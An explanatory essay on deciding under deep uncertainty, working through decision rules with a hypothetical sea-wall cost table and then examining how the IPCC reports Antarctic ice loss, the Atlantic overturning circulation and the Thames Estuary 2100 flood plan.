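# Deep Uncertainty in Catastrophic Risk: Planning for Climate and AI Dangers Whose Probabilities Are Unknown

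## Deep uncertainty and the ways of deciding under it

Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Policy analysts use the term to separate problems such as climate policy from problems such as motor insurance, where an insurer can count millions of past accidents. Counting works less well for catastrophes because the worst of them are rare or have never happened, so there is little record from which to estimate their frequency. Nobody has seen a large ice sheet collapse into a warming ocean or an AI system cause a worldwide disaster. Governments and companies still have to decide what to build and what to permit.

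*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American research institute RAND, gave the definition that later writers have built on. A decision is deeply uncertain when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probability distributions for the important variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Disagreement is enough even when no expert feels uncertain. If ten experts are each sure of a different model, a minister who relies on them still faces deep uncertainty. RAND's current summary of the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps the same three parts.

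Lempert and colleagues illustrate the trouble with models using World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, an early-1970s study for the Club of Rome. World3 had 149 equations and tables, and its runs tended to end in collapse as growth outran resources. Economists objected that the model had no prices. In a real market, a scarce metal rises in price, so buyers use less of it or find a substitute. Other critics thought the model's assumptions about technical progress were too pessimistic, and argued that a late-nineteenth-century modeller using the same equations would have forecast catastrophe for the twentieth century. Comparison with data can settle such disputes when a model makes many short-term forecasts, but a model of the next hundred years can't be tested this way before people have to act on it.

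Probabilities can be hard to settle even when everyone accepts the model. Lempert and colleagues accept that scientists might agree on a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the amount the planet warms for a given rise in greenhouse gases. They see no such prospect for the chance that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. People who agree on every forecast may still disagree about values, such as how much a loss in 2150 should count against a cost today. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, treats this moral uncertainty separately from scientific uncertainty, and much of it would remain even with better measurements of the climate.

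### From Knight to Ellsberg's urn

The idea of deep uncertainty builds on a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for situations in which people can measure the probabilities of the outcomes. Later writers used "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot measure them, because they have neither a record of frequencies nor a symmetry, like that of a die, to calculate from.

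John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year, and held in it that many probabilities have no numerical value. He returned to the point in a later defence of his *General Theory*, in a passage that Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) quote in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on severe uncertainty. Unlike roulette, the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time are uncertain in Keynes's sense, and he wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know."

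The economist Kenneth Arrow questioned the value of this distinction in 1951, remarking that Knight's uncertainties had most of the properties of ordinary probabilities and that people seemed to react to both in about the same way. His objection is fair unless someone can identify a choice that people make differently when the probabilities are unknown.

Three years later the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have settled the question. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he set out seven postulates about preference and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if they gave every event a definite probability and chose the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such a person treats all Knightian uncertainty as risk. The result depends heavily on one postulate, the core of what Savage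 called the sure-thing principle. Under this postulate, if two bets pay the same amount when some event occurs, the size of that payment should not affect which bet a person prefers.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a pair of choices in which many people break that postulate. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black, and many choose red. The same person then chooses between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow, and many choose black or yellow.

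No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is likelier than black. But preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is likelier than red, because yellow pays in both bets. People who choose this way are avoiding unknown odds, not making an arithmetic mistake. Each time, they take the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

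This hurt Savage's theory more than an ordinary lapse would have, because he had offered his postulates as maxims that a reasonable person would want to follow after thinking them over. Ellsberg described reasonable people who thought them over and still chose not to follow them. They acted deliberately, and Ellsberg could describe their behaviour with a simple rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight. His example also answered Arrow's doubts, which he quoted in his first footnote, by presenting a choice in which people treated measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty differently.

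Someone drawing from an urn knows how many balls it holds, what colours they might be and what each one pays. Long-range policymakers have no such assurances, and Lempert and colleagues had policy in mind when they added models and values to the list of things that people might not know. They recall that in 1893, for the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. A few of the 74 predicted rather well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones they would be.

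### Levels of ignorance

There are many degrees of uncertainty between knowing the odds and knowing nothing. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) describes them for analysts who use models to advise governments. Its scale runs from determinism, an unattainable ideal in which everything is known precisely, to total ignorance, in which people do not even know that they do not know.

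The middle of the scale is the useful part. Statistical uncertainty is uncertainty that an analyst can describe adequately in statistical terms, such as the error in a tide measurement. Under scenario uncertainty, the analyst can give a range of possible outcomes but understands the mechanisms behind them too poorly to attach a probability to any one. A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future. Walker and colleagues put the boundary between these two levels where a continuous distribution gives way to a set of separate possibilities without likelihoods. Under recognised ignorance, even the relationships within the system are obscure, and the scientific basis for writing scenarios is weak. Research may remove some of that ignorance, but it can also add to it by revealing complications that nobody had suspected.

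Public bodies often acknowledge a danger without quantifying it, and they may then be at either of two quite different levels on the scale. An agency is at scenario uncertainty if it can describe how the harm would come about but declines to put a likelihood on it, and at recognised ignorance if it only suspects that there is a route to harm and cannot describe it with any confidence. Total ignorance is ruled out, because an agency that names a danger already knows of it. Readers of official documents often have to work out for themselves which of the two levels applies.

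The scale grades ignorance about models and probabilities but leaves out the third part of deep uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how to value outcomes. Walker and colleagues took the modeller's point of view and deliberately set this uncertainty aside as the policymaker's. The scale also grades how much people don't know, but not why. Hopster makes a similar point about the term "deep uncertainty", which usually describes the extent of the uncertainty and not its source. That source could be missing data, conflicting theories or the natural variability of the climate.

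Walker and colleagues want the planning method to match the level of uncertainty, and they borrow a comparison to explain why. Captain Cook could chart his course around the globe years in advance, whereas Lewis and Clark, crossing the American West, could expect forks in the road but could not know where or when they would meet them. For people in Lewis and Clark's position, Walker and colleagues recommend plans that succeed in a variety of situations or are easy to change along the way.

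### A sea wall, and the case for a single number

A hypothetical town must choose between a low sea wall, a high one and a staged one, which is built to a modest height on foundations that can support a taller wall later. Over the wall's lifetime, the sea may rise by a small, medium or large amount. The table gives the total cost of each wall in each case, including flood damage, in £ million.

| | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise |
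|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| High wall | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Staged wall | 40 | 60 | 110 |

Suppose the town's engineers put the probabilities of the three rises at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The expected cost of the low wall is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 200, or 27. The expected cost of the staged wall is 46.5, and that of the high wall is 90.25. A town that minimises expected cost therefore builds the low wall.

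Those three probabilities are the town's prior, the distribution an analyst starts from before seeing new evidence. Now suppose the engineers withdraw it and say they have no idea how likely a large rise is. A Bayesian, someone who holds that rational beliefs take the form of probabilities and change with evidence according to Bayes's rule, will reply that the town has a probability whether or not anyone writes it down, because building a wall is a bet on the size of the rise. Compared with the staged wall, the low wall saves £30 million if the rise is small, makes no difference if it is medium, and costs £90 million more if it is large. A town that minimises expected cost and prefers the low wall to the staged one is therefore treating a small rise as more than three times as likely as a large one. Councillors who build the low wall while claiming to have no view of the odds have acted as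 though they had one, so they might as well state it and let other people criticise it.

This is a serious argument. Even Lempert and colleagues, who think the Bayesian method poorly suited to long-range policy, grant that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. There is also the practical worry that when experts withhold their probabilities, people who know less will supply their own.

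The reply ignores how much evidence supports the number. A probability of 0.05 might summarise a century of tide records and a well-tested model, or it might be an engineer's guess, entered because the software required a value. The expected cost of the low wall is 27 in both cases, so a councillor who sees only that figure cannot tell which kind of probability it rests on. Bayesians can express the difference, because new evidence should change a well-founded probability little and a poorly founded one a lot. That helps in deciding whether to wait and learn more. But if the town has to build this year, the difference has no effect on the expected-cost calculation. Ellsberg's gamblers do take the strength of the evidence into account, and no consistent set of probabilities fits their choices.

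Lempert and colleagues suggest that analysts who do use a probability distribution ask how much it would have to change to alter the conclusion. In the sea wall example, if the medium rise stays at 0.15 and probability shifts from the small rise to the large one, the low wall remains the cheapest until the large rise reaches about 0.21. Engineers can reasonably recommend the low wall if they can defend 0.05 against 0.21 as the probability of the large rise. Otherwise, they shouldn't quote the figure of 27.

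Their other objections concern people more than logic. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so carefully questioning more of them does not solve the problem. And when many parties share a decision, each has a motive to choose probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. A Bayesian could answer that the same parties will also bend scenarios and safety standards to their purposes. That seems right, and it somewhat weakens the objection about motives, but it does not answer the objection about thin evidence.

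### Choosing without a single prior

Around 1950, decision theorists proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities. Maximin, the most pessimistic of them, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the idea for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and Abraham Wald extended it to choices without an opponent. The worst cost is 200 for the low wall, 110 for the staged wall and 95 for the high wall, so under maximin the town builds the high wall.

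Maximin is sensible against an enemy who will find the weak spot, but the sea is not an enemy. Compared with the staged wall, the high wall saves the town £15 million if the rise is large, but costs £50 million more if the rise is small and £30 million more if it is medium. Maximin ignores both of those extra costs. Its answer also depends heavily on which futures are in the table. If someone adds a column for a rise so great that the sea overtops every wall, the choice may depend on that column alone. Some lawyers and moral philosophers still defend maximin where the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

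Savage proposed a less severe rule in 1951, which is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any option could achieve in that future. If the rise is small, the low wall is best at 10, so the high wall has a regret of 80 and the staged wall a regret of 30. If the rise is medium, the low and staged walls tie for best and the high wall has a regret of 30. If the rise is large, the high wall is best at 95, so the low wall has a regret of 105 and the staged wall a regret of 15. The maximum regrets are therefore 105 for the low wall, 80 for the high wall and 30 for the staged wall, so a town following Savage's rule builds the staged wall.

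That agrees with a common instinct to hedge, but the rule can behave oddly. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice among the others, because regret is measured against the best option available. Suppose the town could also move its waterfront inland. This would cost 150 after a small or medium rise but only 20 after a large one, because the national government would then pay most of the bill. Moving has a maximum regret of 140, so the town will not do it. But including it lowers the best result for a large rise from 95 to 20. This raises the staged wall's maximum regret to 90, while the high wall's stays at 80, so the town switches to the high wall.

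Leonid Hurwicz, also in 1951, suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results, with the weight on the best result reflecting the chooser's optimism. If that weight is zero, the rule is the same as maximin. In the original table, the town builds the high wall if the weight is below about 0.23, the staged wall if it is between about 0.23 and 0.75, and the low wall if it is above 0.75. The same rule can therefore lead to any of the three walls, depending on how optimistic the council is, even if nobody has learnt anything new about the sea.

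Satisficing is choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one. If the town could not pay more than £120 million in any future, the low wall fails and the high and staged walls both pass. The councillors can then choose between those two on other grounds, such as the view. A ceiling of £100 million would have left only the high wall, and a ceiling of £90 million would have left nothing. The rule is therefore easier to justify when the town has a good reason for its ceiling, such as going bankrupt at £120 million, than when it has just picked a round number.

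Lempert and colleagues look for robust plans, which do "well enough" across a broad range of futures though they may be best in none. This approach is close to satisficing, and they argue that many decision-makers already reason this way when they cannot trust a forecast. Their own technique, robust decision making, uses a computer for much of the search. It is one of a family of methods called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), which test plans against many possible futures instead of optimising for one forecast.

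Choosing from the cost table alone ignores anything the town has learned about likelihoods from tide gauges and climate models. The town can instead use more than one set of probabilities. Suppose some of the engineers hold the original prior of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, while their more pessimistic colleagues expect a major ice sheet to fail and hold a prior of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Under the pessimistic prior, the expected cost is 186 for the low wall, 94.5 for the high wall and 105 for the staged wall. Each figure is higher than under the original prior, so these are also the worst expected costs across the two priors. A town that wants to minimize its worst expected cost therefore builds the high wall.

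Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this way of choosing a formal basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They assign each option *a* the value

V(a) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here C is the set of priors, s runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of state s under the prior p, and u(a, s) is the utility of option a in that state. The chooser takes the option with the highest V. When the figures are costs, "min" becomes "max" and the chooser takes the option with the lowest V, as the town did.

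The formula reduces to expected utility if C holds a single prior, and to maximin if C holds every possible distribution. It also accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's urn that no single prior could explain. Suppose C holds every distribution in which red has a probability of one third and black has anything from zero to two thirds. The lowest expected payment is then about $33 for a bet on red and nothing for a bet on black, so the formula selects red. For black or yellow it is about $67, against about $33 for red or yellow, so the formula selects black or yellow.

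The choice now depends on which priors are included in C. If the pessimists had held a milder prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the worst expected costs would have been 63 for the low wall, 91 for the high wall and 60 for the staged wall, and the town would have built the staged wall. A Bayesian would reject this procedure and tell the council to average the two groups' priors, weighted by the engineers' credibility. With the pessimists' original prior and equal weights, the staged wall has the lowest expected cost, 75.75, and it remains the best choice for any weight on the pessimists between about 0.19 and 0.81. For this table, the choice is therefore not very sensitive to the weights. But the council still has to put a number on the credibility of experts whose disagreement was the original difficulty.

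Real cases are harder than the sea wall example. The town knows its three possible futures and what each wall would cost in each of them, which places it at scenario uncertainty on the scale of Walker and colleagues. At recognised ignorance, the town could not draw up a table of costs at all. The town has also agreed to measure success in pounds, and a fishing family that stands to lose the beach to a high wall might reject the table altogether. Even with all this settled, supporters of any of the three walls could agree that nobody knows how likely a large rise is. To choose a wall, the councillors must also decide how much weight to give the worst case, or whose probabilities to consider. Admitting ignorance does not by itself select a decision rule, which supports the claim by Andreoletti and colleagues that the correct theory of rational choice is among the things that may be unknown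 under severe uncertainty.

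## How the IPCC reports dangers it cannot quantify

Before a council can debate decision rules, it needs to know what scientists know and how well they know it. For climate change, most governments rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose authors review published research and issue a large assessment every six or seven years. Nobody can put a probability on some of the worst dangers they review. Since 2010, IPCC authors have had common rules for writing about these dangers.

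### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two scales. One is confidence, a judgement of how sound a finding is, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by grading the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. The levels have no numerical meaning, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%.

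The IPCC expresses likelihood in terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. These ranges overlap. Because "likely" starts at 66%, a "likely range" for sea level may leave as much as a third of the probability outside it.

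The IPCC uses two scales, so its authors can report a probability on one and the quality of the evidence on the other. A single expected cost for a sea wall would not separate the two.

How much IPCC authors may state depends on how much they know. If they have a sound probability for an event, or a distribution, they give it, and their confidence in it should be high or very high. If they have only a range, they attach a likelihood when they can and a confidence level when they can't. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they give a confidence level alone, provided the evidence allows it. When scientists understand the processes poorly, authors assign neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. They describe the evidence and the agreement (for instance, "limited evidence, low agreement") and explain what the outcome depends on. Mastrandrea and colleagues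 tell authors to present findings of low or very low confidence only for areas of major concern, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

The same note encourages authors to report on the tails of distributions, because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible. Authors who follow all this advice have to describe the worst outcomes without giving any number they can't support. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, noted complaints that authors applied the rules unevenly in the Fifth Assessment and that the differences between the scales remained unclear.

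### Antarctic ice

Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on rock below sea level. Floating ice shelves around its edge hold back the ice behind them, and warmer air or water can destroy those shelves. The glaciologist John Mercer warned of this in 1978, and added that he could not tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Two mechanisms could make the ice loss self-sustaining. Marine ice-sheet instability can occur where the bed slopes downwards inland. As the ice retreats, its new edge stands in deeper water, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows into the sea faster, so the edge retreats again, and this may continue without further warming. Marine ice-cliff instability begins when an ice shelf breaks up and leaves a cliff of ice facing the sea. A cliff that rises more than roughly 100 metres above the water may collapse under its own weight, exposing another,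 possibly taller, cliff.

In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023), Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues trace how IPCC authors have described these dangers. Several of them helped write the IPCC's recent chapters on sea level. The table paraphrases the wording they collected.

| IPCC report | Rapid Antarctic ice loss by about 2100 |
|---|---|
| First Assessment, 1990 | Rapid disintegration of West Antarctica is unlikely |
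| Second Assessment, 1995 | Ignorance limits any estimate, but the likelihood of a major rise is low |
| Third Assessment, 2001 | Major loss is very unlikely |
| Fourth Assessment, 2007 | No likelihood and no best estimate |
| Fifth Assessment, 2013 | Collapse of marine sectors could add to the likely range, but by no more than several tenths of a metre (medium confidence) |
| Special report on the ocean and ice, 2019 | Instability could push the rise above the likely range (low confidence) |
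| Sixth Assessment, 2021 | Ice-sheet processes under deep uncertainty could add more than a metre under high emissions |

Between 2001 and 2007, the IPCC dropped the wording "very unlikely" and stopped assigning a likelihood. Glaciologists had made a series of surprising observations that their models couldn't explain. Their research had increased uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues warned it can. The first three assessments had treated a process scientists did not understand as one they knew to be improbable.

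The IPCC's 2007 report calculated that faster ice discharge might add up to 0.17 metres to sea level by the 2090s under the highest emissions, but left this out of its totals. Some observers thought it courageous to withhold a likely range that the science could not support. Others expected confusion because the totals included only some ice-sheet processes.

In *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (2016), Robert DeConto and David Pollard added the collapse of ice cliffs to an ice-sheet model and checked it against the high sea levels of past warm periods. Their estimates were much higher than earlier ones. They found that under very high emissions, Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 and by more than 15 metres by 2500.

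Later studies lowered the estimate for 2100. Tamsin Edwards and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 simulations in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability* (2019) and found a most likely contribution of 45 centimetres under very high emissions. They also found that the model could match the geological record without cliff collapse, and that the 95th percentile was then below 43 centimetres. DeConto and colleagues published a revised version of their model in 2021, with a median of 34 centimetres. These results don't refute cliff collapse. If the model fits the geological record equally well with and without the mechanism, researchers can't use that record to decide whether to include it.

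In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Jonathan Bamber and colleagues instead asked 22 specialists for probability distributions and gave more weight to those who had done well on test questions with known answers. For a world 5°C warmer, the pooled median contribution from all the ice sheets was 51 centimetres by 2100, and the 95th percentile was 178 centimetres. With the other causes of sea-level rise included, the central 90% of the distribution extended above 2 metres.

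This is one partial answer to the question of how to weigh experts' credibility, which the sea wall council had to guess. An expert can do well on questions about known quantities and still be wrong about how an ice sheet will behave in 2090. The specialists also gave their views before Edwards and colleagues published their lower estimates.

### Two figures for 2100

The Sixth Assessment Report combines several probability distributions for sea-level rise into "probability boxes", because there was no agreed way to weight them. Suppose one method puts the middle two thirds of its probability between 0.5 and 0.9 metres, and another puts its middle two thirds between 0.7 and 1.6 metres. The combined range runs from 0.5 to 1.6 metres, and under either method the true value has at least a 66% chance of falling within it. The box gets wider as the methods disagree more.

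The IPCC built one probability box from two large comparisons of ice-sheet models and assigned it medium confidence. Under very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, relative to 1995–2014. Across all emissions scenarios, the likely ranges run from 0.28 to 1.01 metres, the span quoted by the Antarctic Environments Portal. The IPCC then built a wider box that added expert elicitation and a single model with ice-cliff collapse, and assigned it low confidence and no likelihood. This wider box is the basis for the statement that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out", which RealClimate (2021) picked out as a new high-end risk scenario.

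The summary for policymakers draws the second figure as a dashed curve along the upper 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box for very high emissions. An 83rd percentile normally means that the chance of a higher value is 17%. Here it means only that the highest of several distributions has 17% of its probability above the curve, and the IPCC did not trust that distribution enough to adopt its odds. It judged the evidence on cliff collapse limited and the agreement low. The Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* explains that scientists know a rise above the likely range is possible but cannot currently quantify its likelihood.

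Kopp and colleagues point out that low-confidence projections exist only for a low-emissions scenario and a very high one, while current policies lead to emissions well between the two. There isn't enough research to say, even with low confidence, at what level of emissions the instabilities would become important.

The phrase "cannot be ruled out" means little on its own, because it applies to almost anything. The IPCC makes it specific by adding a storyline, a description of the physical events that would produce such a rise. Ice shelves would disintegrate earlier than projected, both instabilities would set in widely around Antarctica, and Greenland would lose ice faster than expected. Because the IPCC can describe how the rise would happen, it counts as scenario uncertainty rather than recognised ignorance on the scale of Walker and colleagues.

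Reading only the likely range is like removing the last column from the sea wall council's table. If the rise can only be small or medium, the low wall never costs more than the others, so the council has no reason to pay for anything else. A planner who reads only that range would also miss an argument for cutting emissions, which is that the instabilities add relatively little to the low-confidence range when emissions are low.

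Even for the processes it covers, the likely range leaves up to about a 17% chance of a higher rise. The 2019 special report therefore advised people with little tolerance for risk, such as those planning critical infrastructure, to consider rises above the range as well.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water northwards, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. It helps keep European winters mild. Meltwater from Greenland and the Arctic makes the surface water fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks. The circulation also brings salt north, which means a slowdown can reinforce itself. Continuous measurements began only in the 2000s, and scientists can't yet separate a long-term trend from slow natural swings.

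The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report called a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation during this century "very unlikely", which on the IPCC's likelihood scale means a probability of at most 10%. The Sixth Assessment Report instead expressed "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100. That term comes from the IPCC's confidence scale, which has no numerical probabilities, so the Sixth Assessment removed the 10% ceiling without replacing it. It still expressed much more certainty about a decline in the circulation, which it called very likely under every emissions scenario.

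Climate simulations published in 2025 show why a new number for the risk of a collapse in the Atlantic overturning circulation would be hard to defend. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under extreme climate forcings*, by Jonathan Baker and colleagues, tested 34 models under extreme greenhouse warming or a flood of fresh water into the North Atlantic. The circulation weakened but did not stop completely in any of them. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and most of that water still had to sink in the Atlantic because the circulation that formed in the Pacific was too weak to take it all. Baker and colleagues concluded that a collapse this century was unlikely.

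Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues followed standard model projections beyond 2100 in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*. The northern part of the Atlantic overturning shut down in about 70% of high-emission runs, 37% of intermediate-emission runs and 25% of low-emission runs. Deep winter mixing in the northern seas collapsed first, often decades earlier.

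The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Baker and colleagues looked for a complete collapse and found that a weak circulation survived. Drijfhout and colleagues counted the loss of the northern overturning, even if a shallow remnant persisted, and most of the losses they found occurred after the period covered by the IPCC's statement. Europe could suffer severely in a case that Baker and colleagues would not call a collapse.

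The 70% should not be read as a probability, because the models share assumptions and sometimes code, so their results are not independent. Participants at a 2025 IPCC workshop, whose draft proceedings appear in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), also noted that current Earth system models do not represent the interaction between ice sheets and ocean circulation, and that their resolution is too coarse for some small-scale ocean processes that are important to the AMOC.

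In September 2025, Iceland's National Security Council designated a possible AMOC collapse as a national security risk, its first such designation for a climate impact, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, had briefed the government after new research that August raised what he called "grave concerns" about the current's stability. Iceland would be near the centre of the regional cooling and might be surrounded by sea ice, which would seriously damage its fishing and transport. In Radio Canada International's *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current's possible collapse* (2025), Jóhannsson called a collapse "a direct threat to our national resilience and security".

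Iceland acted without a probability estimate and without contradicting the IPCC, since medium confidence that something will not happen this century still leaves reason for concern. So far, it has committed its ministries to watching the danger and coordinating a response. This costs much less than strictly applying maximin, which would mean preparing for the cold at any cost, and it is easy to justify on almost any view of the odds. Iceland will face a harder choice if it has to spend heavily on harbours or heating for a colder climate while the rest of its planning assumes a warmer one.

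### Keeping the figures apart

One objection to the IPCC's practice is that busy people use the number with a probability and skip the one without. The way others used the Fifth Assessment's sea-level figures gives this some support. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on those figures and had no IPCC author on the team to interpret them. Four treated the likely range as having a 90% probability and one as having 66–100%, when the IPCC authors had meant about 66%. Four made some allowance for extra ice loss in Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as its reason. Five is a small sample, but most of these experts had evidently learned about the danger elsewhere, so the caveat still failed as a warning.

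The usual reply is that a single merged figure would be falsely precise. The projections for 2300 are a good example. Under very high emissions, the model with cliff collapse gives a sea level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, and the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. The average of the two midpoints is about 8.4 metres, which lies outside both ranges.

A competent Bayesian would publish a distribution with two peaks rather than average the midpoints, and would size each peak by the probability that ice cliffs really do collapse in this way. But the IPCC lacked the evidence to give that probability. The Bayesian's best reply, as with the sea wall, is that if the IPCC withholds a probability, port engineers who know less about ice will have to supply their own. This is a real drawback of the IPCC's restraint, but it seems a smaller one than giving the engineers a number that looks as well supported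 as the rest of the table, particularly as they can test a design against 2 metres without knowing how probable 2 metres is. *A Climate Science Toolkit for High Impact-Low Likelihood Climate Risks* similarly distinguishes preparing for the worst from planning for what is likely, and argues that the usual ensembles of projections serve the first purpose poorly.

Some American states have tried arrangements between fully separating ordinary projections from expert elicitation and fully merging them. In 2019, New Jersey's scientific advisers combined the two into the same ranges, and labelled the low end of each range as having a greater than 83% chance of being exceeded and the high end a less than 17% chance. This avoids assigning a false weight to either source, but the high end then comes from a single elicitation, which a reader of the main table could easily miss. Maryland's advisers put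 both kinds of projection in tables in an early draft, but moved the cliff-collapse figures into the text because they feared that readers would not notice the difference in confidence.

The Sixth Assessment put the low-confidence figures beside the likely ranges in the main tables of the sea-level chapter and the technical summary, and labelled each with its level of confidence. This looks like the best of these arrangements, because it shows readers the high figure without overstating the confidence in it. Some users of the projections have done the same. For example, NZ SeaRise's *Shared socioeconomic pathways* gives New Zealanders both medium- and low-confidence projections.

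United States agencies lowered the top of their sea-level planning scenarios from 2.5 to 2.0 metres by 2100 because of the assessment. This shows that they noticed the high figure, but they also turned a rise that "cannot be ruled out" into the top of a range. The IPCC had not ruled out a rise above 2 metres. British scientists had built their own high-end scenario as early as 2009, and London's flood planners used an extreme scenario of this kind. Kopp and colleagues, who favour the new layout, accept that its effect on actual planning still needs research.

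### Proposals for the Seventh Assessment

The IPCC's next assessment will be the first with a chapter devoted to abrupt changes and tipping points. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Hansen, van der Wel and colleagues (2026) describe the preparations in *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences*, the proceedings of a workshop that the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme held in Paris in November 2025.

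Participants at the workshop wanted to drop the label "low-likelihood, high-impact". The IPCC defines it to cover outcomes whose probability is low or not well known, but readers naturally assume that someone has assessed the likelihood and found it low. The Sixth Assessment Report applied the label to its 2-metre storyline, for which it had assessed no likelihood. According to the draft proceedings, the participants proposed "High Impact Potential" events instead, meaning events whose probability is not well known but whose impacts would be severe on a regional to global scale. The new name would avoid implying, without evidence, that these events are improbable, but it would not help planners rank them against one another.

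Participants also suggested examining the consequences of crossing a threshold, by comparing a world in which the AMOC has collapsed with one in which it has not, and by drawing the IPCC's risk diagrams both with and without tipping. Mastrandrea and colleagues had already advised authors in 2010 to consider judging causes and effects separately. For example, an author can have low confidence about whether the AMOC will collapse but high confidence that northern Europe would cool if it did.

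The wording for the AMOC is still provisional. *High Impact events and tipping dynamics*, a set of draft slides by Hegerl, Liddy and colleagues for a scientific review meant to inform the assessment, proposes high confidence that the circulation will weaken and medium confidence that it "will not collapse beyond 21st century". The last phrase could refer to the years before 2100 or the years after, which are very different claims given Drijfhout and colleagues' results.

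The workshop's recommendations do not bind the IPCC, which has neither reviewed nor endorsed the proceedings. The new chapter's working title still contains the words "low-likelihood high impact events". The publication date was also unsettled when governments met in Peru in October 2025. The IPCC proposed publishing all three main reports in 2028, but some countries asked for more time, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

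## The Thames Estuary plan and decisions left open until a trigger is reached

The council in the sea wall example had to make its whole choice at once, but the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has spread a similar choice over a century. Under Thames Estuary 2100, its plan for the tidal Thames, the agency will strengthen London's defences in stages as the water rises. It has left the largest decision, what to do about the Thames Barrier, until 2040.

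The Thames Barrier is a line of steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London. It shuts out storm tides, which occur when a high tide coincides with a surge from a North Sea storm. A storm tide in 1953 killed more than 300 people in England, but London had no working barrier until the early 1980s. The Environment Agency wrote in its *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014) that a primary purpose was to plan ahead instead of waiting for another catastrophe "to provoke society into action".

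### Why the Barrier wears out

The estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review of the plan's first ten years. They include the Thames Barrier and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. The walls downstream of the Barrier are high enough to hold back storm tides, but those upstream, through central London, are lower, so the agency closes the Barrier whenever it forecasts a tide that would overtop them. The gates can stop a storm tide so high that it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

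Sea level rise threatens the Barrier in two ways. Storm tides will eventually be too high for the gates. Well before that, ordinary high tides will exceed the upstream walls, and the agency will have to close the gates more often. Every closure leaves less time for maintenance, so closing too often makes the Barrier less likely to work when it is needed. Closures also delay ships, and the agency expects frequent closures to affect water quality upstream, as it explains in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

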